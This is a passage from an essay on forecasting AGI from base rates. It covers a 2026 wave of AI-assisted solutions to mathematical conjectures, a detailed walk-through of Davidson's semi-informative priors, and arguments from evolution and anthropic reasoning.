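The actual number was 32, roughly a hundred times as many. At the old rate, and assuming problems are solved independently, even three solutions would occur only about once in 300 such periods. At Hisano and Sornette's faster rate, the expected number was 0.5.

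The two samples differ, so the comparison is inexact. The Wikipedia conjectures include historical ones that became famous partly because somebody solved them. A ranking by mentions favours problems that matter to current research, which probably attract more effort. It may also favour problems that have recently been in the news.

But djbinder's history of the most-discussed problems avoids most of this difficulty. Mathematicians solved at most 31 of them in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, which is less than one a year, and never more than four in a single year. In those six months, 32 were solved, a rate of 64 a year and at least 70 times the earlier average. The choice of sample therefore cannot explain most of the change.

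Another way to build a list is to ask AI models which problems matter most. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) does this by having several models compare problems in pairs. It moves solved problems to its earlier editions, so 481 of the 500 entries in its October edition are marked either as open or as open with some cases solved. Anyone measuring progress from that edition alone would find almost none. *TCS500 benchmark*, by Koucký and Rozhoň, avoids this by listing problems in theoretical computer science that were open on 1 January 2026 and keeping them on the list once they are solved.

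### The problems that did not fall

OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 with results were about 9% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems it was given. Most reports concentrated on the successes, and someone who read only those reports could easily think the model solved nearly everything.

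Still, the model did about ten years' work. At 1 in 170 a year, we would expect mathematicians to solve about 24 of the 4,000 problems each year, and the model solved 6%, or about 240. This comparison overstates the gain if the 4,000 included many obscure problems that mathematicians would have solved more quickly.

The failures are also only weak evidence that the remaining problems are hard for AI, because the attempts were limited. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all the results came from one agent and one prompt. Leech and colleagues put the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result.

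The AI systems mostly proved general statements, as mathematicians do. If most of the results had been counterexamples, they might have been less impressive, because a single exception disproves a claim about all shapes or all numbers, and a computer can sometimes find one by searching. Leech and colleagues classified only 78 of the 372 results (21%) as counterexamples. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026) found about 50, or 13%, but it only searched the abstracts for words such as "counterexample". Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

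Publicly available models did less well on a list of problems chosen for difficulty. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks Erdős's problems, picked 68 of the 652 open in August 2026 for their interest and difficulty. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI models a budget of $300 per problem and required proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems. If 1 in 170 open problems is solved each year, we would expect two solutions from a list of this size about every five years.

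The Lean requirement makes this test harder than ordinary mathematics. Epoch AI, the research group behind the benchmark, describes an 18-page proof that took 1.2 million lines to write in Lean, because the Lean version had to prove from scratch a deep earlier theorem that the paper could cite.

Erdős's problems also show that it can be hard to tell when a conjecture was solved. On Bloom's website, 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but some had been solved years earlier, as Quanta Magazine (2026) reports. AI tools later helped to move about 100 more to "solved", mostly by finding solutions that were already in the literature, according to Scientific American. Counting those existing solutions as new discoveries would exaggerate how much AI had accelerated mathematics. They also show that mathematicians had been solving such problems faster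 than the list suggested.

### What the records showed in August

In August 2026 the evaluation group METR examined long-running records in *How much has discovery accelerated?* and found that mathematical discovery had probably sped up somewhat, but that the evidence from fixed lists of problems was weak. The table shows the state of five lists at the time.

| List | Size | Solutions by August 2026 |
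|---|---|---|
| Hilbert's problems (1900) | 23, split into 28 parts | 12 parts, the last in 1998 |
| Smale's problems (1998) | 18 | 5, one with AI |
| Millennium Prize Problems (2000) | 7 | 1 |
| The Open Problems Project (computational geometry) | 78 | 17, only four of them since 2010 |
| Ben Green's open problems | 101 | 13 from 2019 to 2025, then two and a half more |

AI helped solve one of Smale's problems, the Jacobian conjecture, and one and a half of Green's. But these lists are so short that even a large acceleration can be hard to see. From 2019 to 2025, mathematicians solved just under two of Green's problems a year, which would mean about 1.2 solutions in the first seven and a half months of 2026. There were three, if we count the half-solved problem as a success. At the old pace, three or more would happen about 11% of the time.

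Green's list also shows how much the choice of problems affects a base rate. Before 2026, about 2% of his open problems were solved each year, more than three times the rate for the conjectures on Wikipedia. If people were solving the less famous problems on OpenAI's list at a similar rate to Green's, the model's 234 full solutions represented about three years of human work instead of ten.

METR found no clear acceleration in seven optimisation records, including the speed of training two small neural networks, the strength of the chess program Stockfish, and the compression of a fixed sample of Wikipedia. AI had nonetheless contributed to both neural-network records. METR found the lack of acceleration puzzling because a paper in January had reported that AI improved on the best known result for all five optimisation problems it tried. Companies may also have made unpublished discoveries.

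One of the seven records changed two months later. It concerned the number of steps needed to multiply two *n* × *n* tables of numbers, which grows roughly as *n*^ω for large *n*. The best proven upper limit on ω had fallen from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990, but the six improvements after 2010 lowered it by only 0.0024 in total, to 2.3713. OpenAI's October results, listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25, a drop about fifty times as large as the total over the previous sixteen years.

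A proof in November then settled the Riemann hypothesis, which is on Hilbert's, Smale's and the Millennium lists. So METR's cautious reading of the lists was reasonable in August but out of date by the end of November. Some forecasts were too optimistic. METR quotes the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki as predicting in August that about 99% of current questions would be solved by the end of 2026, but 68 of the 100 most-discussed problems were still open in early December.

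### When the process changes

The critic of 2011 was right that a base rate is a good guide only while the process behind it stays roughly the same. For centuries, that process was human mathematicians working with slowly improving tools, so the old rate depended on the mathematicians and their tools as well as on the conjectures. In 2026 AI systems joined them and could attempt thousands of problems at once.

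A forecaster can allow for this. Let *c* be the chance that a new way of solving problems arrives this year, and *p* the chance that it would then solve a given problem before the year ends. The annual chance of a solution is

(1 − *c*) × 1/170 + *c* × *p*.

If *c* is 2% and *p* is 50%, the result is 1.6%, almost three times the old rate. So even a small chance of a powerful new method can affect the estimate more than centuries of data about the old one.

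A forecaster can learn almost nothing about *c* or *p* from the history of conjectures, and needs an inside view of the new method to estimate them. The models' progress from arithmetic to competition problems was a useful but not obvious clue. METR recalls the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel saying in April 2025 that, as far as he knew, language models had not made a single new discovery, despite having memorised almost every known fact.

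Processes can also slow down, as the fusion record did when the next machine became too expensive. It would be a mistake to replace the old base rate with the new one and expect it to last. If 32% of open problems were solved every six months, their half-life would be about eleven months instead of 117 years. But AI systems presumably solve the problems that suit them best first. More and more of the remaining problems will be ones that AI has already failed to solve, so the rate could fall even if the models keep improving.

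The supply of problems may change as well. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) argues that good open problems can run out even though there are infinitely many possible questions, because most are either uninteresting or, "relative to known techniques", too easy or too hard to teach anyone much. In another part of the same statement, quoted by Willison (2026), he says that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it. Mathematicians may respond by keeping their best questions to themselves, which would make future lists of open problems a different kind of sample from the old ones.

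Tao's point about known techniques also applies to long records of failure. As with the AI programmes that closed too soon, a problem's age is evidence of how hard it is with the methods people have used, but much weaker evidence of how hard it is for a system with different strengths. Seventy years of failure by human researchers would therefore be a poorer guide to how hard AGI is if AI systems came to do most of the research.

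### Goals that are expensive to check

Mathematics may have been an unusually easy field for AI to transform, because checking a proof is cheap. If each attempt at a goal costs $300 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, success takes 1,000 attempts on average. The total is about $301,000 if each attempt costs $1 to check, but about $1 billion if each check is an experiment that costs $1 million. An AI system that produced equally good ideas in two such fields would therefore transform the one with cheaper checks much sooner.

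Easy checking also helps during training. METR suggests that AI began to make discoveries partly because developers started training models on whether their answers were right, not only on human-written text. This works for software as well as mathematics, but not for a drug that needs a five-year trial or a business strategy whose results depend on many other things.

However, easy checking cannot be the whole explanation. A computer can also measure the strength of a chess program or the size of a compressed file, but METR found no acceleration in those records. It did find a sharp acceleration in the discovery of security flaws, which are also often easy to check. Reported flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, rose from 6 in all of 2025 to 39 by early August 2026. METR suggests that the differences may reflect how much companies spend on each kind of problem, how much they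 disclose, how well the problem suits language models, or how good the data are.

Solving a problem is also different from using the solution. In October, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the 372 results, although he was sure that some of the ideas behind them would eventually prove useful. AGI would have to handle many tasks where success is slow to appear or hard to judge. The mathematical results are strong evidence that a goal people have failed to reach for a century can then be reached quickly, but weaker evidence that AI will soon master work that nobody can check easily.

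## Davidson's estimate from years of failure

Davidson's 2021 forecast for Open Philanthropy is the most developed attempt to turn the failure to build AGI into a probability. AI's decades of failure include no success from which to calculate a rate. He used them together with the record of mathematical conjectures, which contains nothing about AI but gives a base rate for hard intellectual goals.

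Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI and whether AGI existed yet. He concludes that at the end of 2020, this person should have put the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 at about 8%.

### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen on each of the past *N* days. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising every day, and that before the first day every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance of another sunrise is then (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2), which is the fraction of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days, one with a sunrise and one without.

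For a goal that nobody has reached after *n* years, the same rule gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) for the next year. There were 64 failed years from the Dartmouth workshop to the end of 2020, so the chance of AGI in 2021 was 1/66. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 was

1 − (65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81) = 1 − 65/81 ≈ 20%.

Davidson rejects this answer because the rule has absurd implications for 1956. It would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50% chance of building AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of time unit. The chance of success in the first decade is 83% if we count in two-year periods and 99% if we count in months.

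Laplace's rule goes wrong here because it treats success and failure as equally likely before there is any evidence, when ambitious research rarely succeeds in its first year. Sixty-four years of failure do not fully correct this optimistic assumption, so the 20% is also too high.

### Starting from a lower chance

Davidson still assumes a constant but unknown chance of success, but lets the forecaster choose four inputs. The start date, normally 1956, is when failures begin to count. A trial is a unit of effort that might have succeeded, such as a calendar year. The first-trial probability is the chance that the first trial succeeds, judged before any failures. The number of virtual successes sets how fast failures lower the estimated chance of success.

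The term "virtual successes" comes from Laplace's imaginary days. A forecaster with a first-trial probability of 1/*N* and *v* virtual successes starts as if *v* out of *vN* imaginary trials had succeeded. After *n* real failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

*v* / (*vN* + *n*) = 1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*).

Laplace's rule is the special case in which *N* is 2 and *v* is 1. Davidson calls his version a semi-informative prior. A prior is a probability assigned before seeing the evidence, and this one is semi-informative because it uses general knowledge about research but no knowledge of how AI works.

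A forecaster with few virtual successes is less sure how hard the goal is and changes their mind faster. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 100 years pass without success. The chance for the next year falls to 1/110 with ten virtual successes, 1/200 with one, and 1/1100 with a tenth of one. Davidson thinks the drop to 1/110 is too small, because someone who expected a 1/100 chance each year should find a century of failure somewhat surprising. He thinks the drop to 1/1100 is too large unless we knew from the start that AGI would be either very easy or very hard. He prefers between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes, and mostly uses 1.

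With one virtual success, the chance that the next *m* trials all fail is a product of fractions in which almost everything cancels, as in the calculation for Laplace's rule. This leaves

P(success within *m* more trials) = *m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1).

Davidson's preferred first-trial probability is 1/300. After 64 years of failure, the chance of AGI in the next 16 years, by 2036, is 16/379, or 4.2%. The formula also allows for long waits. In 1956 it would have given a 50% chance of AGI within 299 years and a 20% chance that AGI would take more than 1,200 years.

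### Where the 1 in 300 comes from

Davidson chose the first-trial probability by comparing AGI with four reference classes.

| Reference class | First-trial probability for AGI | His view of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
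| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter view | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

The class of transformative developments gives only an upper limit on the probability of AGI, because AGI is just one of the developments that could be transformative. Davidson assumes that history contains two such developments, and that the chance of one occurring in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. Two cases are a very small sample, and he concedes that AGI's impact may have no real precedent.

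The technologies of 2020 provide a check on whether the method's probabilities are too high. If scientists are working on ten technologies that could transform the world, and the method gives each a high chance of success, we should expect a new transformation every few years. Davidson expected the ten to produce fewer than 0.5 successes in a decade.

The conjectures have the best data, which AI Impacts collected from Wikipedia, but proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. The wave of proofs in 2026 does not change the first-trial probability, because that describes what someone should have believed in 1956, but it does show how badly the assumption of a constant annual chance can fail.

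Davidson combined the four classes informally and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with a best guess of 1/300, "perhaps higher". He considers all four arguments fairly weak and says reasonable people could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction.

### Eleven successes and the missing failures

The class that Davidson trusts most depends on a list of scientific and technological successes. His main report mentions 11 examples with a median completion time of 75 years. A supplement, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, describes them in 10 entries. The entries for genetics and nuclear power each have two end dates, which for nuclear power are those of the atomic bomb in 1945 and the first power plant. Counting both dates for genetics but only the power plant for nuclear power gives 11 durations, with the reported median of 75 years.

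| Development | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam power | First commercial engine, 1712 | 80% of US power, 1860 | 148 |
| Solar power | First solar panel, 1881 | 2.6% of the world's electricity, 2017 | 136 |
| Genetics | Role of DNA unknown, 1927 | Fast sequencing and gene editing, 2020 | 93 |
| Chemistry | Lavoisier's definition of an element, 1789 | Mendeleev's periodic table, 1871 | 82 |
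| Electrification of the US and Britain | 1880 | 1960 | 80 |
| Particle physics | Electron unknown, 1895 | Standard model, 1970 | 75 |
| Computing | First general-purpose digital computer, 1945 | Three billion internet users, 2015 | 70 |
| Flight | No powered flight, 1900 | Moon landing and jumbo jet, 1969 | 69 |
| Antibiotics | Mostly folk remedies, 1900 | Most of today's classes on sale, 1962 | 62 |
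| Genetics | Role of DNA unknown, 1927 | Link between DNA, RNA and proteins, 1957 | 30 |
| Nuclear power | Strong nuclear force unknown, 1930 | First power plant, 1951 | 21 |

These durations depend heavily on which events are chosen as the start and end. Solar panels already worked in 1881, and the next 136 years were mostly spent making them efficient, cheap and common. If the entry for flight ended with the Wright brothers, it would last three years instead of 69. Few of the entries describe a goal that a field announced in advance and then reached, as AGI would be; nobody in 1895, for example, was trying to complete the standard model.

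*Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* acknowledges that Davidson picked the examples because they had succeeded and left out many failed efforts. A naive reading of the list suggests a first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50. Davidson divides his estimate by three to account for the missing failures, which turns 1/100 into 1/300. He is also cautious because AGI may be more ambitious than anything on the list, because it may require thousands of specialised systems, and because scientists may do better when they explore freely than when they pursue a fixed goal.

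The factor of three is a judgement. The eleven developments took 866 years in total, or one success every 79 years, so cutting that rate to a third assumes about 1,730 additional years of failed effort, equivalent to 87 failed twenty-year programmes. Nobody has compiled a list of failures to compare with this. If failed years outnumbered successful ones by ten to one, the right reduction would be elevenfold. The first-trial probability would then be about 1/1100, and the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 1.4% instead of 4.2%.

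Davidson does not make a larger reduction because he considers sustained effort evidence of feasibility. A year counts as a trial only if researchers in a serious field spent it trying to build AGI. Researchers usually abandon hopeless goals, so a field in which they are still trying after many years probably resembles the fields that succeeded more than those that failed. He adds that most experts consider AGI possible.

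This argument has some force, but it shares a weakness with the argument from continued funding: a big enough prize can keep people working on something unlikely to succeed. It also relies on AI research lasting, which nobody knew in 1956 that it would. Davidson accepts this, and imagines telling the person in isolation beforehand that AI would become a serious and lasting field. The same 64 years of research then count against AGI because they didn't produce it, and in its favour because people kept going. This is consistent, but nobody has measured how much the persistence should count.

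### Counting researchers and computation

Calendar years are a crude measure of effort, so Davidson also used two other definitions of a trial. One is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far. An increase from 1,000 to 1,010 therefore counts as much as one from 100,000 to 101,000. He uses percentages because research tends to get harder as a field advances. During the twentieth century, for example, the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology improved at a roughly constant rate.

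He then needed a first-trial probability for the new unit. He assumed that a typical field grows by 4.3% a year, as American research did between 1930 and 2014, and chose the value that would give such a field the same forecast as before. But AI was growing much faster, at about 11% a year judging by the number of published papers. Each year of AI research therefore contained

ln(1.11) / ln(1.043) ≈ 2.5

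typical research years. The 64 failed years become 159, the 16 future years become 40, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40/498, or 8%. The chance doesn't rise by the full factor of 2.5 because the past now contains more failures too.

The other kind of trial is a 1% increase in the most computation anyone has used to train a single AI system. Davidson started from the amount one dollar could buy in 1956. By 2020 the price of computation had fallen by 11 powers of ten, and OpenAI had spent about $4.6 million on training its language model GPT-3, so the amount of computation had grown by almost 18 powers of ten. He assumed that doubling all past research was worth about five doublings of computation, a rough estimate based on image recognition, where better algorithms had cut the computation needed by a factor of 44 in seven years.

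Davidson expected computation to be a hundred times cheaper in 2036, and considered two levels of spending on the largest training run. Everything in the table is converted into typical research years so that the same formula applies to each row.

| What counts as a trial | Failures by 2020 | Further trials by 2036 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 64 | 16 | 4% |
| Researcher-years | 159 | 40 | 8% |
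| Computation, if spending reaches $100 million | 193 | 37 | 7% |
| Computation, if spending reaches $100 billion | 193 | 69 | 12% |

The lower level of spending is already out of date, since the largest models have cost more than $100 million to train, well before 2036. Davidson also tried some rough comparisons with biology, such as assuming a 50% chance of AGI by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain performs in thirty years. Including these raised his average for computation from about 10% to 15%. He admits that they depart from the spirit of the exercise by bringing in speculation about what AGI requires.

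### Combining the models

Davidson gave each of these models an initial weight, reserved some weight for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and then adjusted the weights by Bayes' rule. This adjustment reduces the weight of models that implied a high chance of AGI arriving before 2021.

Davidson first thought this adjustment was optional, but found that forecasts are inconsistent without it. Suppose you think a button has a 50% chance of being broken, and that if it works, it makes a sound on half of all presses. The chance of a sound on the first press is 25%. If silent presses never make you more confident that the button is broken, you will give the second and third presses 25% as well, which implies a 58% chance of hearing at least one sound. That chance can't be more than 50%, because you think there is a 50% chance that the button is broken and can't make a sound.

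The table shows his main inputs and results.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability for a calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on a 1956 start, as opposed to a later one | 100% | 85% | 20% |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
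| **Chance of AGI by 2036** | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| **Chance of AGI by 2100** | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The central estimate rises slowly after 2036, partly because Davidson assumes that AI research will then grow only as fast as research in general and that spending on the largest training runs will stop growing. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a summary of the report, puts the probability of AGI at 10% by about 2044 and at 50% sometime after 2100.

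### How much the failures matter

The table shows how much the failures change the forecast. It gives the chance of AGI within 16 years for a forecaster who has seen no failures and for one who has seen 64.

| First-trial probability | No failures yet | After 64 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 94% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 25% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

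The failures, like the choice of start date, matter most to people who were optimistic at first. Davidson concludes that the failures alone can't justify a probability as low as 1%. Anyone who gives that number must have thought AGI was extremely hard before the failures began, and needs a separate argument for that belief.

The same is true of Davidson's own estimate. In the calendar version, the 64 failures lower the chance only from 5.1% to 4.2%, so nearly all of the answer comes from the first-trial probability. The forecast therefore depends mainly on a list of successes and a guess about how many failures the list omits.

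### Objections and replies

Open Philanthropy published three academic reviews of the report. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern called it "the most serious attempt to estimate when AGI will be developed" that he had seen. A critic later described his review and one by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser as strongly negative. Davidson replied that the quoted passages were about other things. These reviewers objected that the numbers were too precise and that a single probability could not express so much uncertainty, but they did not say whether the estimate was too high or too low.

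Davidson agrees about precision, and says only the first significant figure of his results is meaningful. The objection to using a single probability matters more to people who have to make decisions. Suppose that preparing for AGI is worth 3 if AGI is near and nothing if it is far away, while not preparing is worth 1 either way. In four of five equally credible forecasts AGI is far away, and in the fifth it is near. Preparing is worth 3/5 on average, which is less than 1, so someone who averages the forecasts will not prepare. But someone who wants to limit their worst regret will prepare, because they could lose 2 by not preparing and only 1 by preparing. A single averaged probability hides the disagreement between forecasts that makes the second person cautious.

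Another objection is that AGI did not have the same chance of arriving every year. Nobody could have built it in 1957, and each breakthrough changes the prospects of the next. Davidson replied with a model in which AGI has several independent requirements. If the chance of success in the first hundred years stays at 25%, two requirements raise the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and a hundred raise it to 6.9%. The chance rises because the model shifts probability from the early years, when success was implausible, to later ones.

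That reply assumes we don't know how many requirements people have already met. If we knew that three independent requirements were still unmet after 64 years, even Laplace's rule would put the chance of AGI by 2036 at only 0.2³, or 0.8%. So the constant chance is a reasonable simplification for someone with no opinion about what AI still lacks, but it could badly mislead someone with a well-founded opinion.

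Critics might also worry that the method gives a substantial probability of success to anything people have tried to do, including turning lead into gold. Davidson answers that alchemy would get different inputs, because it began much earlier, deserves a higher initial chance of being impossible, and has hardly anyone working on it now. These are good answers, but they show that the formula relies on the forecaster's judgement to exclude implausible cases.

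He makes a similar adjustment for people who say that humans have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC. Counting every year since then equally would reduce the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2%. But technology advanced very slowly in ancient times. If we weight each year by economic growth or technological progress, the whole period before 1956 amounts to only about 140 to 220 modern years, and the chance is around 3%.

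The choice of reference classes is harder to defend. Reviewers suggested several others, including the time from the first idea of a technology to a working version, and ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and flying to the Moon. Davidson lists these suggestions but does not work out what they imply. The ancient ambitions would help balance the eleven successes because people chose those goals without knowing which they would reach, and most remain unfulfilled.

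The economist Robin Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) opens by criticizing mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions, so that readers must dig for them. Davidson's report is long, but its online calculator lets readers replace his inputs with their own. Epoch AI also stresses how much the estimate depends on the reference classes. Its summary mistakenly gives the first-trial probability as 4% instead of 1/300, and the effect of that error illustrates the dependence, since the calendar version would then put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 15%.

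One online commenter thought the estimate was too low for a different reason. The number of people wondering when AGI will arrive has been growing quickly, so most people who ever wonder about this beforehand will do so shortly before it arrives. If the number keeps doubling, the typical person will wonder about it roughly one doubling time before AGI arrives. But interest in a subject can grow for decades whether or not the goal is close, and people could have made the same argument during any earlier AI boom.

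The best answer to many of these objections would be to test Davidson's method on other technologies. He suggested taking a list of developments that people in 1920 expected to be important, and checking whether the method would have assigned sensible probabilities to those developments. He left that for future research.

### The forecast at the end of 2026

If AGI does not exist by the end of 2026, there will have been 70 failed years, with ten left until the end of 2036. The calendar version then gives

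10 / (300 + 70 + 10 − 1) = 10/379 ≈ 2.6%.

The chance was 4.2% six years earlier, so it has fallen by more than a third. Almost all of the fall comes from having ten years left before the fixed deadline instead of sixteen. The six extra failures lower the chance for the following year only from 1/364 to 1/370, and for the following sixteen years only from 4.22% to 4.16%.

Davidson expected this kind of fall. He suggested that readers who could see that AGI was not about to arrive should count the years to 2025 as failures in advance. Doing so lowered his combined estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%.

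The forecast falls while AI systems improve because it is based only on whether AGI exists. In 2020 GPT-3 could write fluent paragraphs but often got simple arithmetic wrong, and in 2026 AI systems helped settle some of the most famous problems in mathematics. The calendar version counts the years between as six failures, as it would if AI had not improved at all. The versions based on researchers and computation include the growth in effort, but not what that effort achieved.

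Davidson meant his estimate only as a starting point, which people could adjust using their own view of AI's progress. Suppose someone thinks the progress since 2020 was three times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2036 as if it won't. Multiplying the odds by three raises the 2.6% to about 7%. If they think it was ten times as likely, the result is about 21%. To choose the multiplier, they need an inside view of what current systems can do and what they still lack, because the years of failure don't determine it.

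## Evolution as the one programme known to have succeeded

Davidson had to borrow his success rate from other fields because nobody has built AGI. People who reject the pessimistic argument from failure often reply that evolution produced general intelligence in humans without foresight, so engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce it too. Evolution is the only process known to have produced general intelligence, though it is not strictly a research programme because it had no goal.

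The human brain is strong evidence that AGI is possible, but what evolution's success shows about difficulty is much less clear.

### From evolution to engineering

The roboticist Hans Moravec made this argument in 1976, comparing AI to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, break the argument into steps. They define human-level AI as systems that match or exceed people in virtually all domains of interest, which is AGI without the condition on cost.

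1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so is not extremely hard for evolution.
3. If it is not extremely hard for evolution, then building human-level AI is not extremely hard for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

The third step relies on the advantages engineers have over evolution. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that are hard for evolution but relatively easy for a modern civilisation. But evolution had enormous populations and billions of years. Shulman and Bostrom point out that confidence in engineers needs its own evidence, and that anyone confident enough in engineers would not need the argument from evolution.

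Another version of the argument replaces the third step with a claim about computing power. If computers become fast enough to repeat all the searching that natural selection did, engineers could evolve an intelligent program without understanding how it worked. The computation needed to replay evolution would then be an upper bound on the computation needed for AGI. This version also depends on the second step, because if evolution produced intelligence on Earth only by extraordinary luck, replaying it once might not be enough.

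### Why our own existence says so little

The second step does not follow from the first. Even if intelligence arose on only one suitable planet in a billion, the inhabitants of that planet would find that evolution had produced their ancestors, and nobody would live on the other planets to notice the failures. This is an observation selection effect. People similarly remember successful research programmes and forget failed ones, but in this case we cannot see the failures at all.

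Shulman illustrates the problem by comparing intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would not expect to find it on Earth, so its presence in bats and dolphins suggests that it is not. The same reasoning fails for intelligence, because any creature that can ask the question will find intelligence on its own planet.

Suppose the universe has a trillion planets suitable for life, and we give equal odds to two hypotheses. In the easy world, intelligence arises on 90% of these planets. In the hard world, it arises on one in a billion. If we treat Earth as a random pick from these planets, the chance that it has intelligent life is 0.9 in the easy world and 0.000000001 in the hard world, so we should be almost certain that we live in the easy world. But we could only have found ourselves on a planet with intelligent life, so it is not obvious that we may treat Earth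 as a random pick.

Philosophers have proposed two main principles for such cases. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), we should treat ourselves as picked at random from some chosen group of observers. If the group is evolved civilisations, every member finds that intelligence evolved on its planet, whichever world is real, so the odds stay even. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), we should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, other things equal. The easy world has 900 million times as many civilisations, so SIA multiplies its odds by 900 million.

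| | Easy world | Hard world |
|---|---|---|
| Planets with intelligence | 900 billion | 1,000 |
| Civilisations that find intelligence evolved at home | 100% | 100% |
| Probability under SSA | 50% | 50% |
| Probability under SIA | Almost 100% | About 1 in 900 million |

In this example, SIA gives the same answer as treating Earth as a random planet, so anyone who accepts SIA can largely ignore the objection.

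The SSA result depends on the size of the universe. If there were only a thousand suitable planets, the hard world would have about one chance in a million of containing any civilisation, and our existence would be strong evidence for the easy world. The objection is serious because the universe may be far larger than the part we can see.

### Problems with both assumptions

SSA does not specify which group of observers to use, and the choice can change the answer. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that God tosses a coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You discover that your room is one of the first ten. If the group includes everyone God created, you should be 99% sure of heads, because everyone in the heads world is in the first ten rooms but only 1% of people in the tails world are. If the group includes only people who know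 they are in the first ten rooms, the probability of heads stays at 50%.

SIA avoids this problem but can overwhelm almost any evidence. In Shulman and Bostrom's hard case, intelligence arises on one planet in 10^1000. Even if biologists found evidence that favoured this hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one, a follower of SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it was false. SIA also implies that the universe certainly contains infinitely many observers like us, as long as we gave that idea any chance to begin with. Many people find it implausible that we could learn so much about the universe without observing it.

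Even SIA does not favour the hypothesis that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. If intelligence usually appeared quickly, few civilisations would arise on planets as old as ours, and aliens might have colonised Earth before humans evolved. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, under SIA, intelligence could be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not astronomically rare.

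In *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, Burock (2025) objects to treating observers as a special case, since the same reasoning applies to anything selected by an uncertain process. Seen this way, SSA treats us as a civilisation drawn at random from whichever world is real, while SIA in effect treats us as a planet drawn at random that turned out to be inhabited. Nobody knows which better describes our situation, so it makes sense to look for evidence that would matter under SSA too.

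### Clever animals on distant branches

The self-sampling assumption (SSA) guarantees that we will find every evolutionary innovation our intelligence required among our own ancestors, but it doesn't guarantee that we will find those innovations anywhere else. The selection effect therefore does not explain any similar innovation that also appeared in a distant lineage, which biologists call convergent evolution.

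The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems and good memories, and they use tools. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago, and a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose lineage separated from ours about 100 million years ago, are also clever.

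These cases suggest that evolution can get from a simple nervous system to a clever animal without extraordinary luck. They are weaker evidence about how hard human intelligence is to reach, because octopus and crow brains may work in ways that do not scale up, much as Deep Blue's methods were of little use beyond chess.

The animals may also have benefited from some of the same luck as we did. Eyes evolved separately in many lineages, but they all use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. The worm-like ancestor may similarly have had some obscure feature that made large brains possible and was extremely unlikely to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom also note that nervous systems seem to have evolved only once.

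No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, but this is weak evidence that the final stage was hard. Humans now dominate the niche that such a species would occupy, and other human species, such as the Neanderthals, have died out. If the first technological species usually prevents a second, most civilisations will be alone on their planet even if intelligence evolves easily.

### What the timing shows

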